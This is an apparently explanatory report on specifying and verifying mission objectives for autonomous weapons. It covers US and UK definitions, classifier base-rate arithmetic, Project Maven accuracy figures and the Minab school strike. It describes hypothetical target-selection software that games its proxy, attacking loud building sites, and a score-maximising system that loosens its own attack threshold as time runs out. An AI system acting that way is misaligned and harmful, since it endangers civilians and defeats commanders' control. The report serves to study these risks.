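# Specifying and verifying high-level mission objectives for autonomous weapon systems

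## Mission objectives, route tasks and what it means to verify them

A mission objective is an order that states a result to achieve in the world and leaves the means to the system that receives it. A route task specifies the vehicle's own movement, usually as a list of waypoints or a path with tolerances. Military drones have flown route tasks for decades, and armed forces now also want to give mission objectives to unmanned vehicles, including armed ones. Before a force can responsibly give a weapon a mission objective, someone has to show that the weapon will do what the order requires and refrain from what it forbids. Engineers have good methods for showing this about a route task. The methods are weaker for an order to find and attack a certain kind of vehicle, because success depends on facts about other people's vehicles that the weapon can only estimate.

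Consider one armed aircraft without a crew, and two orders that it might receive:

- **ROUTE:** pass within 50 m of six listed points and return within 90 minutes.
- **OBJECTIVE:** for two hours, search an area of 20 by 20 km, attack hostile mobile radar vehicles and nothing else, and make at most two attacks.

To check ROUTE after a flight, an engineer needs a clock and a record of the aircraft's path. The engineer compares the path's smallest distance from each of the six points with 50 m, and the flight time with 90 minutes. The record can be wrong because satellite navigation has errors and an enemy can jam it, but on a test range a ground radar can track the aircraft independently.

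Parts of OBJECTIVE are just as easy to check. The boundary of the area, the two hours and the cap of two attacks are mission limits, which are bounds that a commander sets in advance. An engineer can compare them with the flight record and the number of weapons released. The phrase "hostile mobile radar vehicles and nothing else" is harder to check. Whether a particular truck carries a radar and whether it belongs to the enemy are world conditions, which are facts outside the system that correctness depends on. The aircraft has only a system estimate of them, the conclusion its sensors and software reach, and that estimate may be wrong even when every component on board works as designed.

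### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

An aircraft that can carry out OBJECTIVE without further human input is an autonomous weapon system. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, applies the term to any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Selecting a target means choosing a particular object to attack, and engaging it means attacking it. A weapon that an operator watches and can override still meets the definition if it can attack without further input. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat the American wording as the model of a "standard view" that the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars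 share.

The definition has barely changed since the department first issued the directive in November 2012. The version quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) differs from the present one only in having "human operator" instead of "operator". The revised directive took effect on 25 January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who had led the working group that drafted the 2012 original, called the revision the first major update since then. But in the department's own notice, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) described the directive's core as unchanged.

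It is less clear whether the 2023 text is still in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gives the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the department would offset the risks of a revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing. In July, Tan (2026) argued for a more modest update of the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days ran out on 3 September. Lundgren and Wood still quote the 2023 wording as the department's definition in a draft dated 3 November, which suggests but does not prove that no new definition had replaced it by then.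 A revision could also change the department's procedures without changing the definition.

The definition is very broad. Lundgren and Wood point out that it covers weapons that have existed for decades, such as missile interceptors, landmines and the anti-radiation missiles that home in on radar signals. It requires neither artificial intelligence nor an ability to learn. They warn against including learning in the definition, because a weapon that rewrites its own program in the field almost certainly could not pass the tests that armed forces require before use. The definition would then settle the question of verification in advance. In 2026, a group of government experts meeting at the United Nations agreed on a similar definition for *lethal* autonomous weapon systems only, with the added condition that the engagement results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as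 well, since falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

The definition alone does not show how much a person has delegated to the system. A landmine counts as an autonomous weapon system, yet nobody gives it an objective; it explodes under whatever triggers it. OBJECTIVE requires far more, and the difference is in the order given.

### Specification, verification and validation

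An order in ordinary words is rarely exact enough to check a machine against. Engineers therefore turn it into a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to judge whether the system met it on any given flight. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper by a working group of robotics engineers, informally describes verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements.

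There are several ways to verify that a system meets its requirements. If the system is simple enough, engineers can prove mathematically that it does. This may not be possible for many complex systems, so engineers instead build a model, a simplified description that keeps the features relevant to the requirement, and prove that the model meets the requirement. They can also run many tests in a simulation, which is useful when the real actions could do harm. A result about a model or simulation applies to the real system only to the extent that the model or simulation resembles it.

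Validation asks whether the specification, and the system built to it, do what the users need. Leahy and colleagues deliberately leave it out and cover only verification. For a weapon, the two are hard to separate. Suppose an engineer turns "hostile mobile radar vehicle" into "a vehicle that emits a signal on a stored list". Tests might then show that the aircraft attacks only vehicles of that description. But if a weather service drives a truck whose radar emits a signal on the list, the aircraft will meet its specification by attacking a civilian truck, which nobody wanted. The engineer made the mistake when writing the specification, so checking the aircraft against that specification would not reveal it.

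A specification can also fail by requiring too little. If it contained only the prohibitions in OBJECTIVE (stay in the area, stop after two hours, attack nothing except hostile mobile radar vehicles, make no third attack), an aircraft that circled with its sensors off would satisfy it. The specification must therefore include the duty to search, and someone must define what searching 400 square kilometres means, including whether one pass over each field is enough and whether a vehicle that drives in behind the aircraft counts as missed. ROUTE raises few questions of this kind because it already specifies the quantities to measure.

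### A ladder of orders

The difference between a route and an objective is one of degree. Leahy and colleagues characterise an autonomous system as one that people tell what to achieve and that decides how to achieve it. "Decides" here means that software settles a matter that no person settles, and does not imply that the system has a mind. The table sets out a scale of five kinds of order, from the one that leaves least to the system to the one that leaves most. ROUTE and OBJECTIVE are two points on this scale, some distance apart.

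| Order | What a person still fixes | What no person decides any longer |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to waypoints | Each point and the sequence | The moment-to-moment use of engine and controls |
| Follow a path and avoid obstacles | The path and the permitted deviation | What counts as an obstacle, and which way to go round it |
| Search an area | The boundary, the time and what to look for | Where to look next, how long to look, and which sightings to report |
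| Attack a described kind of target in an area | The description, the area, the time and the number of attacks | Which particular object to attack, when, and whether it fits the description |
| Defend an area | What to protect and which kinds of threat justify force | Whether an attack has begun, which threat to meet first, and when the danger is over |

A vehicle that only follows waypoints needs no information about anything but itself. To avoid obstacles, it must also detect and react to things like masts and other aircraft, and if it fails to detect a mast in its path, it will crash. Whether something is an obstacle is still a physical question and doesn't depend on who owns it.

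A search order requires the aircraft to interpret what it sees and decide what to report. Where it flies next depends on what it has already seen, so two flights under the same order may follow quite different paths and both be correct. An error in interpretation usually results in lost time or a missed sighting. A person can check the reported image before anyone fires, but cannot catch a vehicle that the aircraft never reported.

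An order to attack removes that check. The commander has chosen a kind of object, and the system selects the individual one. Such an order makes the aircraft an autonomous weapon system as the directive defines it, and OBJECTIVE belongs in this case. A sensor error that would produce a useless report during a search now causes an attack on the wrong vehicle.

A commander who orders a system to defend an area also gives up control over timing. The enemy chooses when to attack and in what numbers, so capping the number of engagements risks leaving the area undefended once the cap is reached. The system must judge whether an attack is under way, which means assessing people's intentions as well as identifying the type of equipment they have.

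The ladder does not rank weapons by danger or by how hard they are to verify. The difficulty of verification depends on both what the order leaves open and where the system has to fill it in. A missile interceptor is on the top rung because it defends an area, but a fast incoming missile resembles few other things in the sky. An aircraft looking for trucks among other trucks is one rung lower and may well be harder to verify. Leahy and colleagues make a related distinction when they call a robot in an assembly plant automated rather than autonomous, however independently it works, because people control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict everything it will do. ROUTE comes close to that condition when flown over an empty test range, but OBJECTIVE flown over a populated district does not.

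### Intent, level of autonomy and reward

People often use "mission objective" for several things that need separate checks, including the commander's intent. This is the purpose behind an order and the situation the commander wants at the end, stated so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. The intent behind OBJECTIVE might be to let transport aircraft cross the area safely the next morning. If the radar crews abandon their vehicles, a human pilot who knows this purpose may see no further reason to attack, but the autonomous aircraft has only OBJECTIVE and still attacks. It can also destroy two radar vehicles, as ordered, and leave a third one working that makes the crossing unsafe. Validation checks whether OBJECTIVE serves the intent.

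A level of autonomy describes how much a system does without people, whatever the order. The aircraft could fly ROUTE with its radio off for the whole flight and so operate with great independence, even though the order leaves it almost nothing to decide. If it searches under OBJECTIVE while an operator approves each attack, the objective is the same, but the aircraft no longer works as an autonomous weapon system. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume they edited for NATO, treat autonomy as a capability that a system has within an arrangement of organisations, policies and human control. In one chapter, Theunissen and Suarez argue that high levels of autonomy are not necessarily desirable for many tasks, and that combining human and autonomous control works best. A force can therefore set an ambitious objective while using a modest level of autonomy.

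The term "reward function" comes from machine learning. It is a rule that gives a number to each outcome, and in reinforcement learning a training program adjusts the system's behaviour so as to raise the total. A designer could try to express OBJECTIVE this way by awarding 1 point for an attack on a hostile radar vehicle and taking away 100 points for an attack on anything else. Let *p* be the probability that the object in view is a proper target. An attack then has an expected score of

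*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 100 = 101*p* − 100,

which is above zero whenever *p* exceeds 100/101, or about 99 per cent. A system that maximised this score, with holding fire worth zero, would accept nearly one wrong attack in a hundred at the margin. The order contains no such exchange rate. It allows no wrong attacks at all, and if that is impossible in practice, a commander or a lawyer ought to set the tolerable risk openly instead of leaving it to a figure that an engineer picked for training. A reward function also does its work before the mission, while the objective arrives with the order. Plenty of systems have no reward function, because programmers wrote their rules by hand.

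### The British dispute over "higher-level intent"

British doctrine once counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand the intent behind an objective, not just the objective itself. In a 2017 publication on unmanned aircraft, the Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It also stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapon systems and did not intend to develop any.

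It is reasonable to want a word for a machine that could understand why its commander wanted the radars gone and change its plan accordingly, since it would differ greatly from a missile that homes in on a signal. But Lundgren and Wood object that the definition served a political aim, because it covered so narrow a class that the government could reject autonomous weapons, as it defined them, while giving up little. The definition also differed from what nearly everyone else meant by the term. They argue that a good definition should not guarantee that the thing it defines does not yet exist.

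Engineers also cannot measure "understanding", which is a further difficulty for assurance. The aircraft with OBJECTIVE compares sensor data with a description and acts on the result. It is autonomous under the American test but most likely would not have been under the British one, and the choice of test does not change its chance of striking the wrong truck. The ministry has since replaced the 2017 text. Its 2022 doctrine on air power softens the definition, though Lundgren and Wood still find it narrower than the standard view. The doctrine also repeats, in a new form, the statement that the United Kingdom has no armed autonomous aircraft systems and does not intend to develop them.

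### Giving orders in plain language

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that works with Silicon Valley, announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. DIU (2026) describes this as a layer of technology that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine execution. The Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for unmanned systems, are partners. The group's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wants operators to use plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". OBJECTIVE includes all of these except priorities. Its effect is the attack on radar vehicles, its constraints are the area, the ban on attacking anything else and the limit of two, and its timing is two hours. Because it sets no priorities, the system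 must choose which two to attack if three radar vehicles turn up.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance to companies that operators should be able to give. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a formation order that anyone can check from the positions of the five vehicles. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Holding position is a route task of the simplest sort, and whether something has crossed a line on the map can be measured. But whether that something is a *threat* is a world condition, so this one word puts the order at a higher level than a route task. The order also doesn't say what the vehicles should do once the threat has crossed. A human subordinate would fill that gap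 from training and knowledge of the situation, and the software has to fill it too, or ask.

The orchestrator may not be able to ask its operators, because the guidance requires it to work with intermittent communications, and possibly one day with no outside connection. The guidance also requires the display to give operators a realistic picture of their contact with the vehicles, to prevent "false assumptions of control". Neither of the quoted orders tells a vehicle to attack anything, though DIU's acting deputy director, Michael Dodd, expects the software to affect the "lethality and effectiveness" of the systems it directs.

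With ROUTE, the operator enters six coordinates and the aircraft flies to them. With a spoken order, orchestrator software first translates the words into detailed commands, which the vehicles then carry out. Someone has to verify this translation, because the vehicles can execute the commands perfectly even if the translation is wrong. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from a Washington research institute, makes the related argument that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone that delivers the force. If that is right, a specification for the aircraft alone covers only part of what needs checking.

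The Pentagon announced on 19 November 2026 that it had advanced the programme. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the evaluation focused on software that works with many types of vehicle and lets operators task, manage and understand them in complex surroundings. The announcement stresses ease of tasking, which doesn't show that the software interprets orders correctly, and gives no figure for how often it misread one. The Pentagon will publish the results when the challenge ends. Demand for such software is likely to grow because the Pentagon plans an Autonomous Warfare Command. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) cites a memo saying the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

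Whether drones are acting as autonomous weapon systems can depend on the exact order they are given, as an experiment called Swarm Forge shows. The Pentagon's research and engineering branch ran it on 8 January 2026, and one leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts can be true if the operator pointed out three particular tanks and the leader drone then found them again. In that case a person selected the targets, and the drones were not acting as autonomous weapon systems in the directive's sense. If the operator had named only a kind of target and an area, the leader drone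 would have selected the targets and the drones would have been acting as an autonomous weapon system, but the video would have looked the same.

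## What a mission objective demands of perception and classification

If an operator names only a kind of target, the aircraft has to recognise the individual targets itself. Perception turns sensor readings into conclusions about the vehicles the aircraft encounters, and classification assigns an object to a type.

### Dividing the objective into requirements

No sensor can be right about everything, so an engineer has to work out what perception must get right, and how often. Pinto (2023), in *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives a method for this. In a cyber-physical system, software controls physical equipment. Pinto divides an autonomous cyber-physical system into two functions: situational assessment, which turns sensor data into an internal picture of the world, and decision-making, which uses that picture to choose actions.

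In Pinto's notation, *W* is the set of situations that the world can be in and *W′* is the set of pictures that the system can form. Many situations can produce the same picture. Decision-making uses only the picture, so it treats all those situations alike, even if an attack would be proper in one and a disaster in another. OBJECTIVE therefore requires that if the aircraft would attack on a given picture, an attack must be proper in every situation that could have produced that picture, or in all but a very small share of them.

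Pinto argues that an estimate only has to be accurate enough for good decisions, so the engineer starts from what the system can do, which Pinto calls its capabilities. For each capability, the engineer writes down when the system may use it and how the system will find out whether it worked. Those conditions become requirements on situational assessment. Decision-making must then combine the capabilities to achieve the objective within its limits.

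The capabilities that OBJECTIVE requires include searching, following a vehicle, attacking it and flying home. Before an attack, the aircraft must establish that the vehicle is inside the area, carries a radar, belongs to the enemy and is still a proper target. Afterwards it must establish whether the attack succeeded, because an aircraft that cannot recognise a wreck may use its second attack on a vehicle it has already destroyed. These checks are requirements on situational assessment. Covering the area in two hours, choosing between candidates and stopping after two attacks are requirements on decision-making.

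Pinto works through an unarmed example, a drone landing at a port for air taxis. The landing software relies on the assumption that the drone's estimated position is off by more than a permitted error with probability at most β. Situational assessment guarantees that the estimate is within that error with probability at least α. This guarantee satisfies the assumption if 1 − α ≤ β. If the landing software can tolerate an error of more than 2 m once in 1,000 landings, then β = 0.001, and the position estimate must be within 2 m at least 999 times in 1,000. Separate teams can build and check the two parts because each has its own numerical requirement.

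The position requirement then splits further. Satellite navigation meets it only in uncluttered surroundings. A ground station also meets it in clutter, but has a limited range. Neither is good enough at a cluttered spot beyond that range, so Pinto requires the environment there to be uncluttered. The owner of a landing site can ensure this. OBJECTIVE may need a similar condition, for example that no civilian vehicle in the area carries a radar like the enemy's. Nobody can ensure that in enemy-held territory, so the commander can only try to find out whether it is true, and give a different order if it is not.

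Accuracy requirements also work differently for a classifier. A position estimate can be off by 1 m and still be good enough for a landing. A classifier either mistakes a milk lorry for a radar vehicle or it doesn't, so the requirement can only limit how often this error happens, not its size.

### What the aircraft must establish about each vehicle

Suppose the aircraft's camera passes over a truck beside a barn. The software has to detect the truck by separating it from the background, and then classify its type. A mobile radar is a truck with an antenna, but so are a television broadcast van and a temporary telephone mast.

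The aircraft cannot tell whose truck it is from the type alone. Opposing armies may use the same models, especially if they once had the same supplier, and troops capture and reuse each other's equipment. The truck's current status also depends on more than who owns it, since the crew may have surrendered or medics may be using it to carry the wounded. That status can change between classification and impact, so the aircraft has to keep checking even if its first answer was correct.

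The mission objective requires the system to detect each vehicle and correctly identify its type, ownership and status. If each of these four judgements were right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, all four would be right for only about 92 per cent of vehicles.

The aircraft must also be able to recognise when its evidence is inconclusive. Pinto's specification language has an operator for this, under which a system "knows" a statement if the statement is true in every situation the system cannot distinguish from the present one. Suppose the drone's positioning equipment can fail without any sign, and its position estimate is good enough only while the equipment works. The drone then does not know that its estimate is good enough, even when nothing has failed. Similarly, if the armed aircraft's camera can develop a fault that leaves the images looking normal, the aircraft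 does not know that its classifications are good enough.

Many classifiers attach a confidence score, such as 0.97, to each answer. The score is useful only if about 97 in every 100 objects that receive it are of the stated type. A vehicle unlike anything in the training examples can still get a high score. Pinto distinguishes random noise, which nobody can remove, from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which engineers can reduce at a cost. Uncertainty about an unfamiliar vehicle is due to lack of knowledge, and averaging more readings from the same camera will not resolve it.

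A specification should therefore allow "unknown" as an answer and state what the aircraft does next, such as looking again or holding fire. It should also limit how often the aircraft may give that answer, for the same reason it must include a duty to search.

### Physical properties and status properties

Shape, size, heat, movement and radio emissions are physical properties. A sensor can measure them with some error, and an engineer can check the measurement against a better instrument. Sensors cannot directly measure status properties, such as being a civilian, surrendering or being wounded, because these depend on factors such as a person's role, intentions and health, and on how the law treats those factors. The legal question is a separate problem for whoever writes the requirements.

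People infer status from physical signs such as raised hands, a white flag or a red cross on a roof. Software can learn to recognize the same signs, but they are only evidence. A man lying still beside a vehicle may be asleep, wounded, dead or taking aim. Pinto describes a similar problem in self-driving cars. Their sensors measure quantities such as the travel time of a laser beam, but their decisions depend on facts such as what another road user intends. Nobody can write an exact rule for inferring those facts from the measurements, so engineers have the software learn an approximation from data.

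The approximation may rely on the wrong indicator. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) describe a hypothetical system that is tasked with reducing the enemy's presence and measures its success by how much gunfire it detects. It begins attacking building sites and firework displays because they are loud. The example is rather extreme, but a stored list of radar signals fails in the same way when it also matches a weather service's truck.

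Better sensors do not remove this problem. Suppose the area contains five radar vehicles of the same model, four of them hostile and one now used by a civilian airport. If all five look alike and emit the same signals, even a classifier that never mistakes one model for another will give the same answer for each. If it classifies them all as hostile, only 80 per cent of its answers are right. To do better, the aircraft needs information from elsewhere, such as a record of the sale to the airport. Training labels for a status property may also be wrong, because they usually rest on a person's judgement.

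### Why most classifications of rare targets can be wrong

When targets are rare, a classifier with good scores could be wrong most of the times it reported one, even if every hostile radar vehicle looked different from every other vehicle.

Say the area in OBJECTIVE contains 2,000 vehicles, 4 of which are hostile radars. The base rate, or the share of the objects met that really are targets, is then 0.2 per cent. The classifier correctly picks out 95 per cent of the targets. Its false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets that it classifies as targets, is 1 per cent. If the aircraft examines every vehicle once, it can expect

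- 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 correct classifications as a target, and
- 0.01 × 1,996 ≈ 20 false ones.

Only 3.8 of the roughly 23.8 vehicles identified as hostile radars, or 16 per cent, are hostile radars. If the aircraft attacked two of these vehicles at random, on average about 1.7 of the attacks would hit something else. The cap on attacks limits the number of mistakes but does not make either attack more likely to be correct.

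Overall accuracy would not show this. The classifier labels 99 per cent of the 2,000 vehicles correctly, but one that never reported a target would label 99.8 per cent correctly.

The calculation is easier to adapt when it uses odds. The odds that a reported target is real equal the odds before classification multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate:

(4 / 1,996) × (0.95 / 0.01) ≈ 0.19,

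or about 19 right answers for every 100 wrong ones. For 95 per cent of the reports to be right, the odds must be 19 to 1. The false-alarm rate would then have to be

(4 / 1,996) × (0.95 / 19) ≈ 0.0001,

which is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times lower than before. For 99 per cent to be right, it would have to be about 1 in 52,000.

The following table gives the share of reported targets that are real, with the detection rate held at 95 per cent.

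| Hostile radars among 2,000 vehicles | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 66% | 95% |
| 40 | 66% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 400 | 96% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The same classifier can therefore do very well in a trial and badly on a mission. If half the vehicles on a test range are targets, 99 per cent of the reports from a classifier with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate will be right. A trial report should give the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that a commander can combine them with an estimate of the base rate in the area. That estimate is uncertain, because no one knows exactly how many radars the enemy has placed there.

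An engineer can lower the false-alarm rate by requiring stronger evidence before the classifier reports a target, but the classifier will then miss more real targets. If the detection rate falls to 50 per cent, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 1 in 19,000 for 95 per cent of the reports to be right. Observing one vehicle several times can help to the extent that the errors are independent. Demonstrating a rate as low as 1 in 10,000 takes a very large number of trials.

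The calculation assumes that all non-targets are equally likely to cause a false alarm, but in practice some are more likely to than others. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 vehicles are broadcast vans, and the classifier mistakes every van, but no other vehicle, for a radar. Its false-alarm rate is still about 1 per cent, but the whole risk falls on the people in those vans, and a second look would probably repeat the error. A requirement that sets only an average rate would permit this, so the specification needs separate false-alarm limits for the kinds of vehicle that most resemble the target.

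### Target recognition in the field

Few figures have been published on how well such software works in war. The best known concern Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for applying AI to intelligence and targeting. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). In bad conditions, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent.

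By these figures, people were ahead of the software at the time, and conditions mattered a great deal. The figures include no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell from them how often a reported target was real. If we treat 60 per cent as a detection rate and use it in the example above with 1 per cent false alarms, about 11 per cent of the reports are right. With the analysts' 84 per cent, the share is only about 14 per cent. The share of correct reports depends much more on the false-alarm rate, which nobody has published, than on the gap between people and software, even though that gap looks large in the published comparison. The figures are also more than two years old, and the software may well have improved since.

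There is even less evidence from Ukraine, where both sides use drones on a huge scale. Livingstone quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who says that automatic targeting captures "less than half" of targets because of camouflage. The developer has direct experience, but this is an interview remark rather than a measurement. It also concerns missed targets, so it doesn't show how often the software picks out the wrong object.

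Investigators can also look at what happens to civilians after a force introduces the software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines the software's early use in American strikes in Somalia and finds that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that the software reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI had already made targeting more precise. It is weaker evidence that the software caused the harm, because the number of strikes, the commanders' rules and the fighting can change over the same period.

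Performance falls in bad conditions partly because a classifier learns from examples, and its measured error rates apply to conditions like those in the examples. Colijn and Podar point out that a long war changes a system's operating environment and that armies may change their uniforms. Without retraining, a classifier then gets worse even though no part of it has broken. Pinto adds that other actors learn from and adapt to what an autonomous system does, whereas the physical laws behind an ordinary control problem stay the same.

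An enemy adapts deliberately, using camouflage to lower the detection rate and decoys to add objects that resemble targets. If the improved classifier, with its false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, accepts decoys as often as real radars, 20 decoys will cut the share of correct reports from 95 per cent to about 17 per cent. The classifier will report about 19 decoys along with 3.8 real targets and 0.2 other vehicles. An attack on an empty decoy may harm no one, but it uses up one of the two attacks that OBJECTIVE allows. Any published error rate therefore needs a description of the conditions under which it was measured, including any deception.

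### The strike on the school in Minab

A status can also be correct when recorded but wrong by the time someone acts on it. On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). According to Airwars, by June the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, though it had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Iranian military base.

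The school stood next to a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Livingstone, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary American inquiry found the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still labelled the building as military. In a letter of 24 July to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Kaine's office (2026) cited public reporting that an analyst had questioned this label as early as 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that the analyst's note never reached the people who needed it because their computer systems were not connected.

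People had a large part in the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says the site was probably a fixed target on a list that analysts had built over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike, but they had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

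AI's role is disputed. Albergotti's sources blamed people and said that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. But *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to American officials, the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, helped identify priority targets in the campaign. Bloomberg later reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery and staffing cuts (summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, EconoTimes, 2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October. Maven may only have repeated a label that analysts had entered years earlier,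 in which case the analysts made the error and the software helped spread it.

This does not make Minab a failure of an autonomous weapon system. Reports describe the weapons as Tomahawk cruise missiles, and a person most likely chose where to send them. The missiles seem to have carried out their route task correctly. The error was in the building's recorded status. An aircraft with OBJECTIVE would depend on similar records whenever it used stored information to decide whether a vehicle was hostile.

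Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the software met the requirement to recognise when the evidence is inconclusive, but nothing in the process forced anyone to act on the alerts. In Pinto's terms, the missing requirement was on decision-making. It would have prohibited attacking a target if the information on its status was older than a set limit, until someone had checked it again. The UN mission likewise concluded that the United States had failed to "do everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective".

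Having a person approve each target may not fill this gap. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A reviewer who sees only the outdated label the software used is likely to repeat its mistake. To catch the error, the reviewer needs newer or independent information and enough time to examine it.

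## What a mission objective demands of decision-making

Even with perfect information about every vehicle in the area, an aircraft would face choices under OBJECTIVE that never arise under ROUTE, such as where to look, when to attack, which target to attack first and when to stop. If a designer writes no requirement for one of these choices, the software still makes it, using whatever rule its programming or training happened to produce.

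### The choices that OBJECTIVE leaves open

The aircraft has to decide which ground to search first. If its camera covers a strip 1 km wide and it flies at 200 km/h, it needs the full two hours to cover 400 square kilometres once, with no time for turns or second looks. It may never reach the ground it leaves until last. The search sequence also affects how many mistakes to expect, because an aircraft that starts along the main roads will see more civilian vehicles and so have more chances of a false alarm. A designer could require the aircraft to examine at least 80 per cent of the area at a stated image quality and to report which parts it missed. This requirement doesn't set the sequence, so a commander who cares about it has to specify it in the mission order.

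The evidence needed for an attack depends partly on classification error, but the aircraft must also choose between attacking now and looking again, at the risk that the vehicle drives off. Here the designer would set a minimum probability that the vehicle is a proper target and a maximum age for the latest observation, and would require both to stay fixed throughout the mission. Otherwise a system that maximises a score can shift its own threshold. Under the earlier scoring, a right attack earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100. Early in the flight, saving the weapon for a better opportunity might be worth half a point, so the system attacks only if the chance of error is below about 0.5 per cent. In the last minute an unused weapon is worth nothing, so it attacks if the chance of error is below about 1 per cent. The tolerated risk has doubled only because time is running out.

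With three hostile radars and two permitted attacks, the aircraft needs a ranking. It will probably find the radars one at a time, so it also needs a rule for whether to attack the first one or save the attack for one that may matter more. Because the commander, unlike the software, knows which radar endangers the next morning's transport flight, the software should be required to apply the ranking in the commander's order and never work out its own. If the order has no ranking, the software should ask for one or follow a default that the commander has seen in advance.

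Parts of an order can also conflict. A headwind can make ROUTE's 90 minutes impossible, but an engineer can learn that from the weather forecast before take-off. Under OBJECTIVE, conflicts depend on what other people do. For example, a radar vehicle that the aircraft is following may drive out of the area, so that the duty to attack it conflicts with the boundary. One simple solution is to require that every prohibition outranks every duty. This works for OBJECTIVE because an aircraft that stays inside the area and holds fire breaks no prohibition. It works less well for an order to defend an area, where holding fire may let an attack through. The designer must also define the moment at which each limit applies, since a missile released just before the two hours end may land after them.

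OBJECTIVE does not specify whether it is met when the aircraft has made two attacks, when it has destroyed two radars, or when no hostile radar remains in the area. The aircraft cannot confirm that no radar remains, because it may not detect one hidden in a barn. A designer would therefore end the mission on events that the aircraft can measure, such as the second weapon release, the end of the two hours or a recall, and would require a separate estimate of what the attacks achieved.

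Finally, the objective must count returning with both weapons as a correct result, because there may be no hostile radar in the area, or fog may keep every candidate below the evidence threshold. The aircraft must also record the reason. Pinto likewise suggests that designers may need to require a system to explain why it could not find a plan or achieve a goal.

### How software chooses among actions

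A planner is software that works out a sequence of actions before the system carries it out. It has a list of possible actions, each with its required conditions and expected effects, and a cost function, which is a formula that assigns a number to each predicted outcome. The planner tries out sequences in an internal model of the world and selects the one with the lowest cost. Under OBJECTIVE, it might compare spending six minutes on a second look at a truck with flying on to unsearched ground. People decide how much those six minutes count. As Pinto notes, cost functions encode human preferences, including preferences about what is safer or more ethical, and the planner applies them to a future it can't predict with certainty.

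Since predictions go wrong, the planner has to replan from the current situation when circumstances change. Pinto points out that the running time of optimisation software is hard to predict, so a designer cannot always guarantee a timely response when the objective changes. If a commander cancels an attack, the aircraft must not continue with the old plan just because the new one is not ready.

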